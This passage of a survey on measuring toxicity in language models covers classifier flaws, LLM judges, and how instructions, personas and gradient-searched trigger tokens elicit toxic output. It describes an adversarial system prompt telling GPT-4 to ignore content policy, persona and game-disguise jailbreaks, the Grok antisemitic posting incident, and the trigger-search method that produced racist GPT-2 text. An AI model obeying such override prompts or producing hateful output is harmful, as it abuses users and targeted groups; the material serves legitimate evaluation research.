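Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model, without explaining why it should fit. The fit can be poor. Two measures are useful here. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. Researchers often combine them as

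F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for a perfect classifier and close to 0 if either measure is very low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets from the US Congress in which Perspective's scores were compared with human judgements of incivility. Its F1 never exceeded 0.33, whatever the threshold. This doesn't show that the tool measures toxicity badly, because toxicity and incivility are different concepts. It does show how little one can stand in for the other.

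Early versions also gave high scores to harmless sentences that named a minority, such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw's slides about the problem show a naively trained model that gives 0.82 to an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* says that the human labels were accurate but the selection of comments was skewed. Most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as harmless examples. This worked for the listed terms, but the fix depended on which terms Jigsaw chose.

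Later studies found that Perspective API still flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and missed implicit hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of Jigsaw, OpenAI and Amazon. All five missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged replies that argued against hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

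Errors also varied with language. The 2026 review cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. German text, in contrast, scored too high. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that a moderator relying on the scores would act against four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Comparisons of a model's toxicity in different languages, such as those by Jain and colleagues, may therefore partly reflect differences in how the classifier scores each language.

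Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective API was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and own tests for bias, so outsiders could find and document Perspective's faults. The makers of closed competitors have released much less. The review also cites evidence that Perspective detected hate speech in real social media posts better than academic classifiers did, although its results were still very poor.

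### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Developers at several companies used Perspective API to choose which texts to remove from their training data, and researchers then tested the resulting models with the same tool. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the tool for both purposes hides its errors.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences in African-American English. A developer who uses it to filter training data removes many of these sentences, and the model learns to write less of the dialect. The classifier then flags less of the model's output, so the model's toxicity score improves even though the lost language was harmless. Implicit hate that the classifier fails to flag stays in the training data, and the classifier misses it again when the model reproduces it.

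Researchers have used Perspective API both to label training examples for some methods of steering a model away from toxic text and to show that those methods worked. This is a flawed test, because a method that had only learned which text the classifier scores as non-toxic would do well on it.

The logic is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues support their position paper with published cases but do not measure the effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by grading a model with human raters or with a classifier that wasn't used to train it.

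### What the closure changes

Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and states in its closure notice that it won't help users move to another service. After 31 December 2026, researchers will no longer be able to check an old score by repeating it, or add a new model to an old table on equal terms. They will also be unable to follow the advice to rescore everything with the current version.

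Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective API to score 77 public datasets, and they released the results. The archive holds scores for 5.9 million texts on toxicity and five related attributes, such as insult and threat. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. Anyone who builds a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective API's.

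The archive cannot score a new model's output. It holds scores only from the mid-2026 classifier, so researchers cannot use it to reconstruct the versions behind results from 2020 or 2023. Perspective API doesn't show which version of a model produced a score, so the archive records the time of each query. The archive contains identifiers and scores but no texts. Researchers must get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

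In studies of language models, the old outputs are more useful than the old scores, because other researchers can score published text with a new classifier and compare it with the output of newer models. Results published only as averages will remain tied to a tool that no longer exists. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the scoring models, which would solve most of these problems.

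### Open classifiers and moderation services

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can download it and keep a fixed version, so its scores won't change without their knowledge. However, its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Its developers warn that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

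OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts harmful text into 13 categories. OpenAI can change the model behind the endpoint without changing its name, so researchers who switch to it may again face unannounced changes.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared several classifiers on posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo by fans of otome games, a kind of romance game. COLD is a classifier for offensive language in Chinese, and the last row shows a detector built on the language model DeepSeek-V3.

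| Classifier | Precision, Weibo | Recall, Weibo | F1, Weibo | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit | F1, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| COLD | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On Reddit, COLD found none of the toxic posts but still classified 95% of all posts correctly, because hardly any were toxic. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a tool can detect abuse when abuse is rare. OpenAI's service missed most of the toxic posts on both platforms. This may partly be because it looks for categories such as hate, harassment and self-harm, and a post can be rude without falling into any of them. Fan slang is also hard to classify, and the tools might rank differently on chatbot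 output.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to check the inputs and outputs of other models. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes two from Meta. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, and lists the kinds of harm it finds. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also handles images. Users of such models can write the policy that defines "unsafe", so researchers can state exactly what counts as toxic in an experiment. But Hartmann and colleagues note that the definition then depends on who writes the policy, and that researchers rarely track versions of these policies.

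A guard model can come close to human judgement on attacks written in ordinary English. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compared Llama Guard with four human raters on 100 responses by Llama 2 chat models to adversarial prompts. Llama Guard agreed with the raters 78% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 83% of the time. Llama Guard put the attack success rate at 77%, compared with 70% for the raters. The raters also wrote the paper, though they did not know how Llama Guard had classified the responses. The test covered harmful responses in general, not only toxic ones.

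Performance in other languages is less certain. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier for Polish, reports that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts. The paper's own classifier competes with those models, so an independent test would be useful.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is toxic. Published comparisons with human ratings mostly report high agreement. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of languages spoken in Singapore, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judgements on 93.25% of 400 items. On labelled hate speech examples from two test sets, its accuracy was 98.7% in English, 98.5% in Chinese, 93.7% in Malay and 93.3% in Tamil. The study also built its prompts from those test sets, so the accuracy may be lower on freely generated text.

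A single agreement figure also doesn't show which way the errors go. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language model judge with human raters on 500 responses from models that accept speech. They agreed on 90.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.81, but the judge called 43 safe responses unsafe and only three unsafe responses safe. The judge's labels give an attack success rate of 45.2% on this sample, compared with 37.2% from the human labels. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused the request and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative, and the judge labelled the response unsafe because of its topic.

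In another study, the automatic judge was too lenient. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had one person label 618 responses to attacks without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person found 494 successful attacks, of which the judge detected 69%. The sample consisted mostly of responses on which the judge had abstained or contradicted itself over five attempts, so the judge is probably more accurate overall. Still, where its five verdicts were split, it agreed with the person no more often than chance. Asking a judge several times shows which cases are difficult, but taking the majority verdict does not resolve them.

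### How errors distort a comparison

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is truly toxic. A classifier flags a share TPR of the toxic outputs (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate). The measured share of toxic output is then

m = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

The judge in *SARSteer* has a true positive rate of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.14, so a model with no harmful output would appear to fail 14% of the time. When few outputs are actually harmful, most of those that such a judge flags are false positives.

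If the classifier's error rates are the same for both models' outputs, the measured difference in toxicity is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The measured difference is therefore smaller than the true one but in the same direction. If the error rates differ, the measurement can show a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

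In 1.25 million news comments, Yue and Vance found that the language model Claude Haiku often mistook direct address for hostility. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the other raters, flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Because people use "you" more often later in a conversation, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as conversations went on, while the human labels showed it falling slightly.

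Giving Haiku the preceding comment made the false trend stronger. Choosing a judge with better overall agreement would not have reliably fixed the problem. In a smaller sample, Haiku agreed with the human raters better than the open model Gemma did when both flagged as many comments as the raters, but only Gemma's labels showed the correct downward trend. Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, so this error may not carry over to tests of language models.

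Similar errors could easily affect those tests, though. A defence that teaches a model to explain its refusals at length would produce more of the responses that confused the judge in *SARSteer*, and might look worse than one that produces curt refusals. An attack that changes a model's style could look more or less successful for the same reason. An overall check of the judge against human ratings would not reveal this bias. Researchers need human ratings of a random sample from each model or condition they compare, and can use them to correct the automatic counts. For the news comments, Yue and Vance calculate that a thousand well-chosen human labels are enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

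## Instructions and personas that call for toxic output

Most prompts in the fixed sets are unfinished sentences, so the model has to infer what kind of text should follow. With a chatbot, users and the company that deploys it can tell the model to be polite, to be offensive or to play an offensive character. Instruction tuning makes a model better at following all of these instructions, so it can lower toxicity when the model is told to be polite and raise it when the model is told to be offensive.

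### InstructGPT under three instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured both effects in InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to prompts, written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

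A harmful request creates a conflict between helping the user and avoiding harm. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but asked their contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The training therefore did little to teach the model to refuse such requests.

The toxicity test used 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly from harmless to very toxic. Each model continued every prompt three times at temperature 0, once with no instruction, once with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and once with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average Perspective API score of the continuations.

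| Model | No instruction | Respectful instruction | Offensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.228 | 0.211 | 0.250 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | 0.228 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| GPT-3, 6 billion | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| InstructGPT, 6 billion | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.512 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

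Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. Its training mainly made it more responsive to instructions. Switching from the respectful to the offensive instruction raised the largest InstructGPT model's toxicity score by 0.204, compared with only 0.052 for the largest GPT-3 model. Given the offensive instruction, InstructGPT wrote very toxic text even when the prompt was harmless.

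The increase seems to come from the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, and it scored 0.256 after the offensive instruction, lower than GPT-3. However, its continuations fitted the prompts worst, and the researchers suspect that many were very short or broken.

Contractors rated the largest models' continuations of 1,729 prompts and confirmed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without an instruction. They did not rate the offensive condition, so the result for that condition depends on Perspective API alone.

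### DecodingTrust and the system prompt

By 2023, OpenAI's models were much less toxic by default, but a hostile instruction still made their output much more toxic. *DecodingTrust* tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which accept a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that sets the chatbot's role, tone and style. The company that builds a product on the model usually writes this prompt, and ordinary users normally can't change it.

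The researchers used two sets of 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. One contained toxic prompts that the dataset marks as "challenging" because they are especially effective at eliciting toxic text. The other was a random sample of the non-toxic prompts. The benign system prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant. The adversarial one added that the model could ignore OpenAI's content policy and human morals, and that rude and toxic language was preferred. The user's message repeated these additions. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations of up to 150 tokens.

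| Model and system prompt | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci), none | 0.84 | 0.43 | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, benign | 0.37 | 0.13 | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, benign | 0.38 | 0.11 | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5, adversarial | 0.86 | 0.76 | 98% | 99% |
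| GPT-4, adversarial | 0.94 | 0.91 | 100% | 100% |

With the benign system prompt, GPT-4 produced toxic text for 0.3% of the non-toxic prompts and sometimes refused to continue the toxic ones. With the adversarial system prompt, it produced at least one toxic continuation for every prompt in both sets.

With the adversarial system prompt, both newer models scored far higher for toxicity on non-toxic prompts than GPT-3 did. But GPT-3 received no hostile instruction, so these figures don't show that it would have been less toxic under the same conditions. The InstructGPT experiment provides better evidence because every model received the same three instructions.

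*DecodingTrust* also tested 33 system prompts on the toxic set. Some told the model to swear or gave it examples of toxic answers. Others disguised the task, for instance as a game in which offensive answers earned points. GPT-4 was generally more toxic than GPT-3.5 with these prompts, and the researchers suggest this is because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. This explanation is consistent with the InstructGPT results, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in size and training, and the experiment did not separate these factors.

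### Personas

An instruction can lead a model to write abusive text without mentioning abuse. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, used the system prompt to assign ChatGPT one of 90 personas, many of them well-known people such as the boxer Muhammad Ali. They had it write about groups, countries and professions and continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, then scored the more than half a million resulting texts with Perspective API.

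Depending on the persona, the toxicity of ChatGPT's output rose by up to six times. Whatever the persona, ChatGPT also wrote roughly three times as much toxic text about some groups as about others, so some of the variation came from the model's own tendencies rather than the persona.

These results are for ChatGPT in early 2023, and they don't distinguish faithful imitation from gratuitous abuse. A novelist who asks for dialogue for a brutal dictator may want an offensive answer, but Perspective API scores the words without accounting for the intended speaker.

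Several system prompts in *DecodingTrust* also used personas. They asked the model to play someone known for offensive remarks, an OpenAI employee or another chatbot with an unpleasant character. One character's name was an acronym for its bad manners, and asking the model to play it could be enough to produce toxic output. A filter that looks for explicit requests to be rude could miss such a prompt.

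### Reasoning models in 2026

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can train an instruction-tuned model further to do this, but that training usually rewards correct solutions in mathematics or programming and may not reinforce earlier safety training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared ten such reasoning models with five instruction-tuned ones, all openly available and with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

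The comparison covers three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for good solutions. In distillation, it learns from the output of a stronger reasoning model, here DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers gave the models the 1,200 toxic prompts from *DecodingTrust* with 14 system prompts. Three of the system prompts were neutral, six called for toxic language or used role-play and similar tricks to produce it, and five forbade it. Perspective API scored only the final answers, not the reasoning before them. The paper's "toxicity probability" is the toxic fraction, the share of all responses that score at least 0.5.

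The paper averages the reasoning models' scores for each training method and compares each average with that of all five instruction-tuned models. With neutral system prompts, the average score was 17.7 out of 100 for the instruction-tuned models, 41.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 31.4 after reinforcement learning and 20.3 after distillation. But each method was applied to a different set of models, and some of the instruction-tuned models were much more toxic than others. The next table, calculated from the paper's results for individual models, compares each reasoning model only with its own baseline.

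| Method | Neutral, baseline | Neutral, reasoning | Adversarial, baseline | Adversarial, reasoning | Non-toxic, baseline | Non-toxic, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.0 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 49.2 | 18.7 | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.7 | 31.4 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 6.8 | 20.9 |
| Distillation | 20.0 | 20.3 | 37.7 | 45.1 | 15.6 | 13.8 |

With matched baselines, reinforcement learning shows the largest increase under neutral prompts, although the paper's averages make supervised fine-tuning look worst. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because one of the reinforcement learning models, DeepScaleR, was trained from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under neutral prompts, DeepScaleR scored 23.6 and the distilled model 23.3, so nearly all of DeepScaleR's increase over the instruction-tuned baseline came before reinforcement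 learning.

The models with supervised fine-tuning differed from InstructGPT. Their average score was 41 when the system prompt forbade toxic language and 49 when it called for it, a gap of 8 points, compared with almost 29 for their baselines. This training apparently weakened the effect of the system prompt in both directions, so that an instruction to be offensive added little toxicity and an instruction to avoid offence removed little.

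The effect of distillation varied widely around the average. With neutral prompts, two of the four distilled models were more toxic than their baselines and two were less toxic. Toxicity fell from 32.6 to 15.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose from 8.1 to 19.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The same Llama baseline shows that a model can follow instructions and still resist hostile ones. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 8.1 with both neutral and adversarial system prompts. Less than 4% of its responses to the adversarial prompts were toxic, compared with 54% for its distilled version.

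The researchers propose that the models became more toxic because their behaviour had drifted away from that of the instruction-tuned models. They measured this drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a prompt x is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = E_y∼P [log (P(y | x) / Q(y | x))],

where P is the reasoning model's distribution of responses, Q is the baseline's, and E_y∼P means the average over responses drawn from P. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. On toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, it was 346 for DeepScaleR, 357 for the distilled model and 474 for the model with supervised fine-tuning, all with 1.5 billion parameters. The last of these was also the most toxic. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, though, and because the measure adds up differences over all tokens, long reasoning increases it even if each token differs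 only slightly. The researchers themselves call the analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

One of the adversarial system prompts told the model that some swear words and insults stood for ordinary words such as "the" and "you". A model that followed this rule would fill a harmless sentence with obscenities. A classifier would probably score the response as toxic, even though the response would show only that the model can be made to print the words, not that it expressed hostility.

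### What the prompts have in common

Toxic prompts can also elicit toxic output without any hostile instruction, because models tend to continue in the style they are given. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* used the prompts from *DecodingTrust* to test seven open models and looked for words and sentence structures that lead to toxic output. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each with and without instruction tuning.

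On toxic prompts, instruction tuning lowered Llama's expected maximum toxicity from 0.84 to 0.56 and Mistral's from 0.86 to 0.66. On non-toxic prompts, Llama's fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and Mistral's from 0.35 to 0.19. The responses often repeated the kind of abuse in the prompt, such as an insult or a sexual remark. In one case, the model completed the insult and then declined to engage with such language.

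The paper reports a toxicity probability of 63% for Llama 3.1 Instruct on the toxic prompts. It defines this measure as an average score, but that can't be right, because the figure is higher than the expected maximum for several models, and an average can't exceed the expected maximum. The measure is more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic response. In the study of reasoning models, only 3.2% of the same model's responses to these prompts were toxic under neutral instructions. The two results may be closer than they look, because if each response has a 3.2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic response in 25 independent tries is about 56%.

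To find the words responsible, the researchers selected prompts whose outputs scored at least 0.8 and used Layered Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each token of the prompt contributed to the output. Nouns made up 25% of the tokens with high contributions, verbs 14% and adjectives 12%. The most common grammatical label among these tokens was "root", which marks the main word of a sentence, usually a verb. The researchers conclude that nouns, including the names of minority groups, and short, direct sentences make toxic output more likely.

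The evidence for this is weak. The analysis left out prompts that led to harmless output, and those prompts might contain just as many nouns. Every sentence has a root, so roots are bound to be common in a collection of short sentences. A better test would change one feature of a prompt at a time, for example by replacing the name of a group or turning a command into a question, and then compare the outputs.

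### Robustness or policy

Whether toxic output on request counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted the model to do. Ouyang and colleagues knowingly allowed InstructGPT to carry out harmful requests. They argue that harm depends on where people use the output, and give the example of toxic text generated to train a better toxicity classifier. By this standard, an offensive continuation from InstructGPT isn't a successful attack, because the model did what it was trained to do. But the researchers also call this obedience perhaps their models' greatest limitation. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, for instance, GPT-3 only added more questions, while InstructGPT gave practical advice.

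OpenAI, however, had trained GPT-4 to avoid toxic output, and its refusals cited a content policy. A few sentences in the system prompt overrode that training and made the model abusive on every test prompt. The test assumed that the attacker could write the system prompt, which a business customer can do but an ordinary user could do only by finding a way around the chat application. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 had little protection against a hostile customer or a hijacked system prompt, but it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could achieve.

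Toxic output is easier to judge as a failure when the system prompt forbids it, because the model has then disobeyed the operator. In the 2026 study, 38% of the responses from the 14-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning were toxic under such system prompts, compared with 10% for its baseline. The text the model had to continue was toxic, but nobody had asked for more abuse.

This distinction also affects comparisons between models. If one developer allows insults in fiction and another forbids them, a test that counts every insult will rate the second model as more robust even if both models follow their policies perfectly. To compare the models fairly, evaluators need to either apply the same rule to both or judge each output against its developer's policy.

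### Grok in July 2025

Hostile instructions can also reach a deployed chatbot by accident. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

In a statement on X on 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the language model, not the model itself. According to the company, the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The update had brought back old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Musk had earlier written that Grok was too compliant with its users.

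The Verge reported that xAI had also changed Grok's published system prompt shortly before the incident. In the new text, xAI instructed the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company later removed that text. Both accounts include instructions as part of the explanation, but not the same instructions. Outsiders can't determine how much each set contributed without running the same model with and without it on the posts Grok answered.

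These instructions told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the conversation, but none called for antisemitism. Some of the conversations were already hateful. Separate laboratory experiments had shown that models become more toxic when told to be less inhibited, and that they tend to continue toxic text with more of the same. In Grok's case both effects could act together, and the public could see the results.

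### How often users encounter toxic output

Researchers can use logs of real conversations to estimate how common toxic output is. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected a million conversations between visitors to a public website and 25 language models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations. In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record the conversations. At least one of two classifiers flagged about 10% of the users' messages and 6% to 7% of the chatbot's.

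These figures overstate how often users encounter abuse. Most of the flagged messages in *WildChat* were sexual, and sexual text need not be rude or hateful. The services also attracted people who wanted free and largely anonymous access, and these users may have tested the limits more often than ordinary customers. But classifiers miss some implicit hate, and such datasets don't include people who want to keep their conversations private.

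The totals also don't separate users who asked for toxic text from users who received it unexpectedly. To separate them, researchers would have to examine each flagged response together with the messages before it. A flagged response to a request for insults may show that the model follows instructions, while an insult in reply to a homework question is a failure under almost any policy.

Contractors checked the outputs of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on real prompts from OpenAI's early customers for sexual or violent content and for remarks that denigrated a protected group. Ouyang and colleagues found such cases too rare to detect a significant difference between the models. In an experiment on the same kind of model, a one-sentence instruction to be offensive had produced a large difference. The risk therefore mattered little in most uses at the time, but a user could easily elicit toxic output.

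In laboratory experiments, researchers can keep the prompts and the model the same and change only the instruction, so they can attribute a difference in toxicity to it. These experiments can't show how often people would give that instruction. Logs record what people ask for, but users who write hostile prompts may differ from other users in many ways, and companies change their models and system prompts over time. Researchers could combine the two methods by rerunning logged conversations with different system prompts. For the Grok incident, xAI could rerun the original posts and publish how often each set of instructions led to antisemitic replies.

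## Searching for trigger tokens in undefended models

The experiments above tested only hostile instructions and personas that people had thought to write. A program can instead search for a string of tokens that makes toxic output likely, whether or not the string makes sense. Researchers developed the first such searches on undefended models such as GPT-2. Most are white-box attacks, because they use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try.

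### Why text is harder to search than images

An attacker can change an image gradually because each pixel is a number. The gradient shows how to change every pixel to make a program more likely to misclassify the image. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, which still produces an image, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

A language model also works with numbers. It uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, which for the smallest GPT-2 model is a list of 768 numbers. The gradient gives a direction in which to move this embedding, but a small step leads to a point that is not the embedding of any token. An attacker who can only submit text therefore has to switch from one token's embedding to another's.

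Trying every possible token replacement would take too long. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and testing all of them at one position takes one run of the model per token. There are about 1.6 × 10^28 possible six-token prompts.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes another difficulty. Attackers usually want a change that people won't notice. For images they can keep the change in pixel values small, but in text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This matters less when the goal is toxic output, because the attacker has no original text whose meaning must stay the same.

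### The first-order token swap

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced a fast way to choose which letters to change when attacking a text classifier. Their target read news articles letter by letter and sorted them by topic. They used a single gradient to estimate the effect of every possible letter change, instead of running the classifier on each changed text. Changing one letter of "mood" made the classifier label an article about a South African township as science and technology, with 95% confidence.

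In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to whole tokens. They looked for universal triggers, short strings that cause the same kind of failure when added to any input.

The search needs a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the behaviour the attacker wants. Let e be the embedding of the token now at some position of the trigger, L(e) the loss with that token, and g the gradient of the loss at e. If another token with embedding e' takes its place, the new loss is approximately

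L(e') ≈ L(e) + (e' − e)·g.

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as if it changed along a straight line. The dot multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. Since L(e) is the same for every candidate, the token with the lowest estimated loss is the one that minimises

(e' − e)·g.

The program can compute this score for the whole vocabulary with less work than a single run of the model.

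Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the current token has embedding e = (0, 0), the gradient is g = (1, −2) and the current loss is 5. The exact losses in the last column are invented.

| Candidate | Embedding e' | Score (e' − e)·g | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 6 | 5.7 |
| B | (0, 1) | −2 | 3 | 3.3 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −3 | 2 | 3.9 |

C has the lowest score, so the search picks C and runs the model to compute the exact loss. The loss is 3.9, down from 5, but the drop is smaller than estimated. A search that also checked B would find an even lower loss. The approximation is only reliable close to e, and the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart, so the scores are used to shortlist tokens for exact checks.

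For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues shortlisted 100 candidate tokens for each position in the trigger and kept the one with the lowest exact loss. They went through the positions from left to right and then started again. The method can also keep several versions of the trigger at once, which is called beam search, but they kept only one and suspected that a larger search would have given better results.

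This procedure does not select for readable text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also attributes the nonsensical phrases it produces to updating each token separately.

### One trigger for racist output

Wallace and colleagues tried to make the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user had typed. Their loss was

E_y∼Y, t∼T Σ_i log(1 − p(y_i | t_adv, t, y_1, …, y_i−1)),

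where t_adv is the trigger, t is the user's text, y is a racist target text and y_i is its i-th token. E means the average over the sets of targets Y and user texts T. Each term falls as the model gives the next token of the target a higher probability.

Because nobody can list all racist texts or all user inputs, Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as user inputs. They then found that thirty racist statements they wrote themselves worked about as well, even with the user's text left out of the search. The targets only steered the search towards prompts that made similar text likely, so the model didn't have to reproduce any of the thirty statements.

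The search started from the token "a" repeated six times and ended with a six-token string that was nonsense except for a word for Black people at the end. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations of this trigger and labelled them by hand. They then gave the same trigger to the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, which they hadn't used in the search.

| Label | GPT-2, 117 million | GPT-2, 345 million |
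|---|---|---|
| Explicitly racist | 63% | 58% |
| About race, not explicitly racist | 20% | 18% |
| Offensive but not racist | 25% | 21% |
| None of these | 2% | 3% |

The figures for the smaller model add up to 110%. The 25% is probably a misprint for 15%, which would fit the paper's statement elsewhere that 98% of the samples were about race or offensive.

When the prompt was only the trigger's last word, 2 of 100 samples were explicitly racist. The nonsensical tokens therefore caused most of the racist output. The difference between 63% and 58% is too small to matter with 100 samples per model, so the trigger transferred with little or no loss. Transfer was easy here, though, because the two models share a design and training data.

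The experiment is weaker evidence that the trigger was universal. All the labelled samples began with the trigger alone, and the paper shows only a few examples in which a user's text followed it. The researchers also labelled the samples themselves, and they acknowledge that such judgements are highly subjective. For example, they labelled as racist an invented news report about a politician's remarks on Black voters, which another rater might have judged less severely.

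### Why a nonsensical trigger works

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, took the same trigger apart. They first gave it unchanged to OPT-350M, a model from Meta, which also produced racist text. They then altered the trigger in several ways:

- When they deleted words from the left, racist output became less frequent with each deletion.
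- Of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words, only six led to coherent racist text, and five of those six kept the original last word at the end.
- When they replaced the last word with the name of another ethnic or religious group, or with a nationality, the model wrote offensive text about that group instead.
- When they replaced it with random English words, only five of 100 led to problematic output.

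The last word apparently set the subject, and the rest of the trigger made the text hostile. This was a single trigger, and the counts came from small samples that the researchers read themselves.

Subhash and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger much as it would process a readable racist prompt. To test this, they compared the distances between GPT-2's internal representations of the trigger, its target statements and several other groups of sentences. The trigger was closest to the target statements and to other racist text. It was further from positive sentences about the same ethnic groups, so the shared subject doesn't fully explain the result. However, they measured distances only after compressing the representations into fewer dimensions, which they warn can give an incomplete picture.

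Triggers for other topics worked less well. Subhash and colleagues used one trigger to elicit claims that the Earth is flat and another to elicit opposition to vaccines. Both lay close to sentences on each side of the dispute, and the model sometimes argued for vaccination or against a flat Earth. These triggers seem to have conveyed the topic but not reliably the opinion.

### AutoPrompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search for a harmless purpose, to find out what masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text, had learned from their training. The results of such tests depend on how the prompt is worded, and a badly worded prompt makes a model appear to have learned less than it has.

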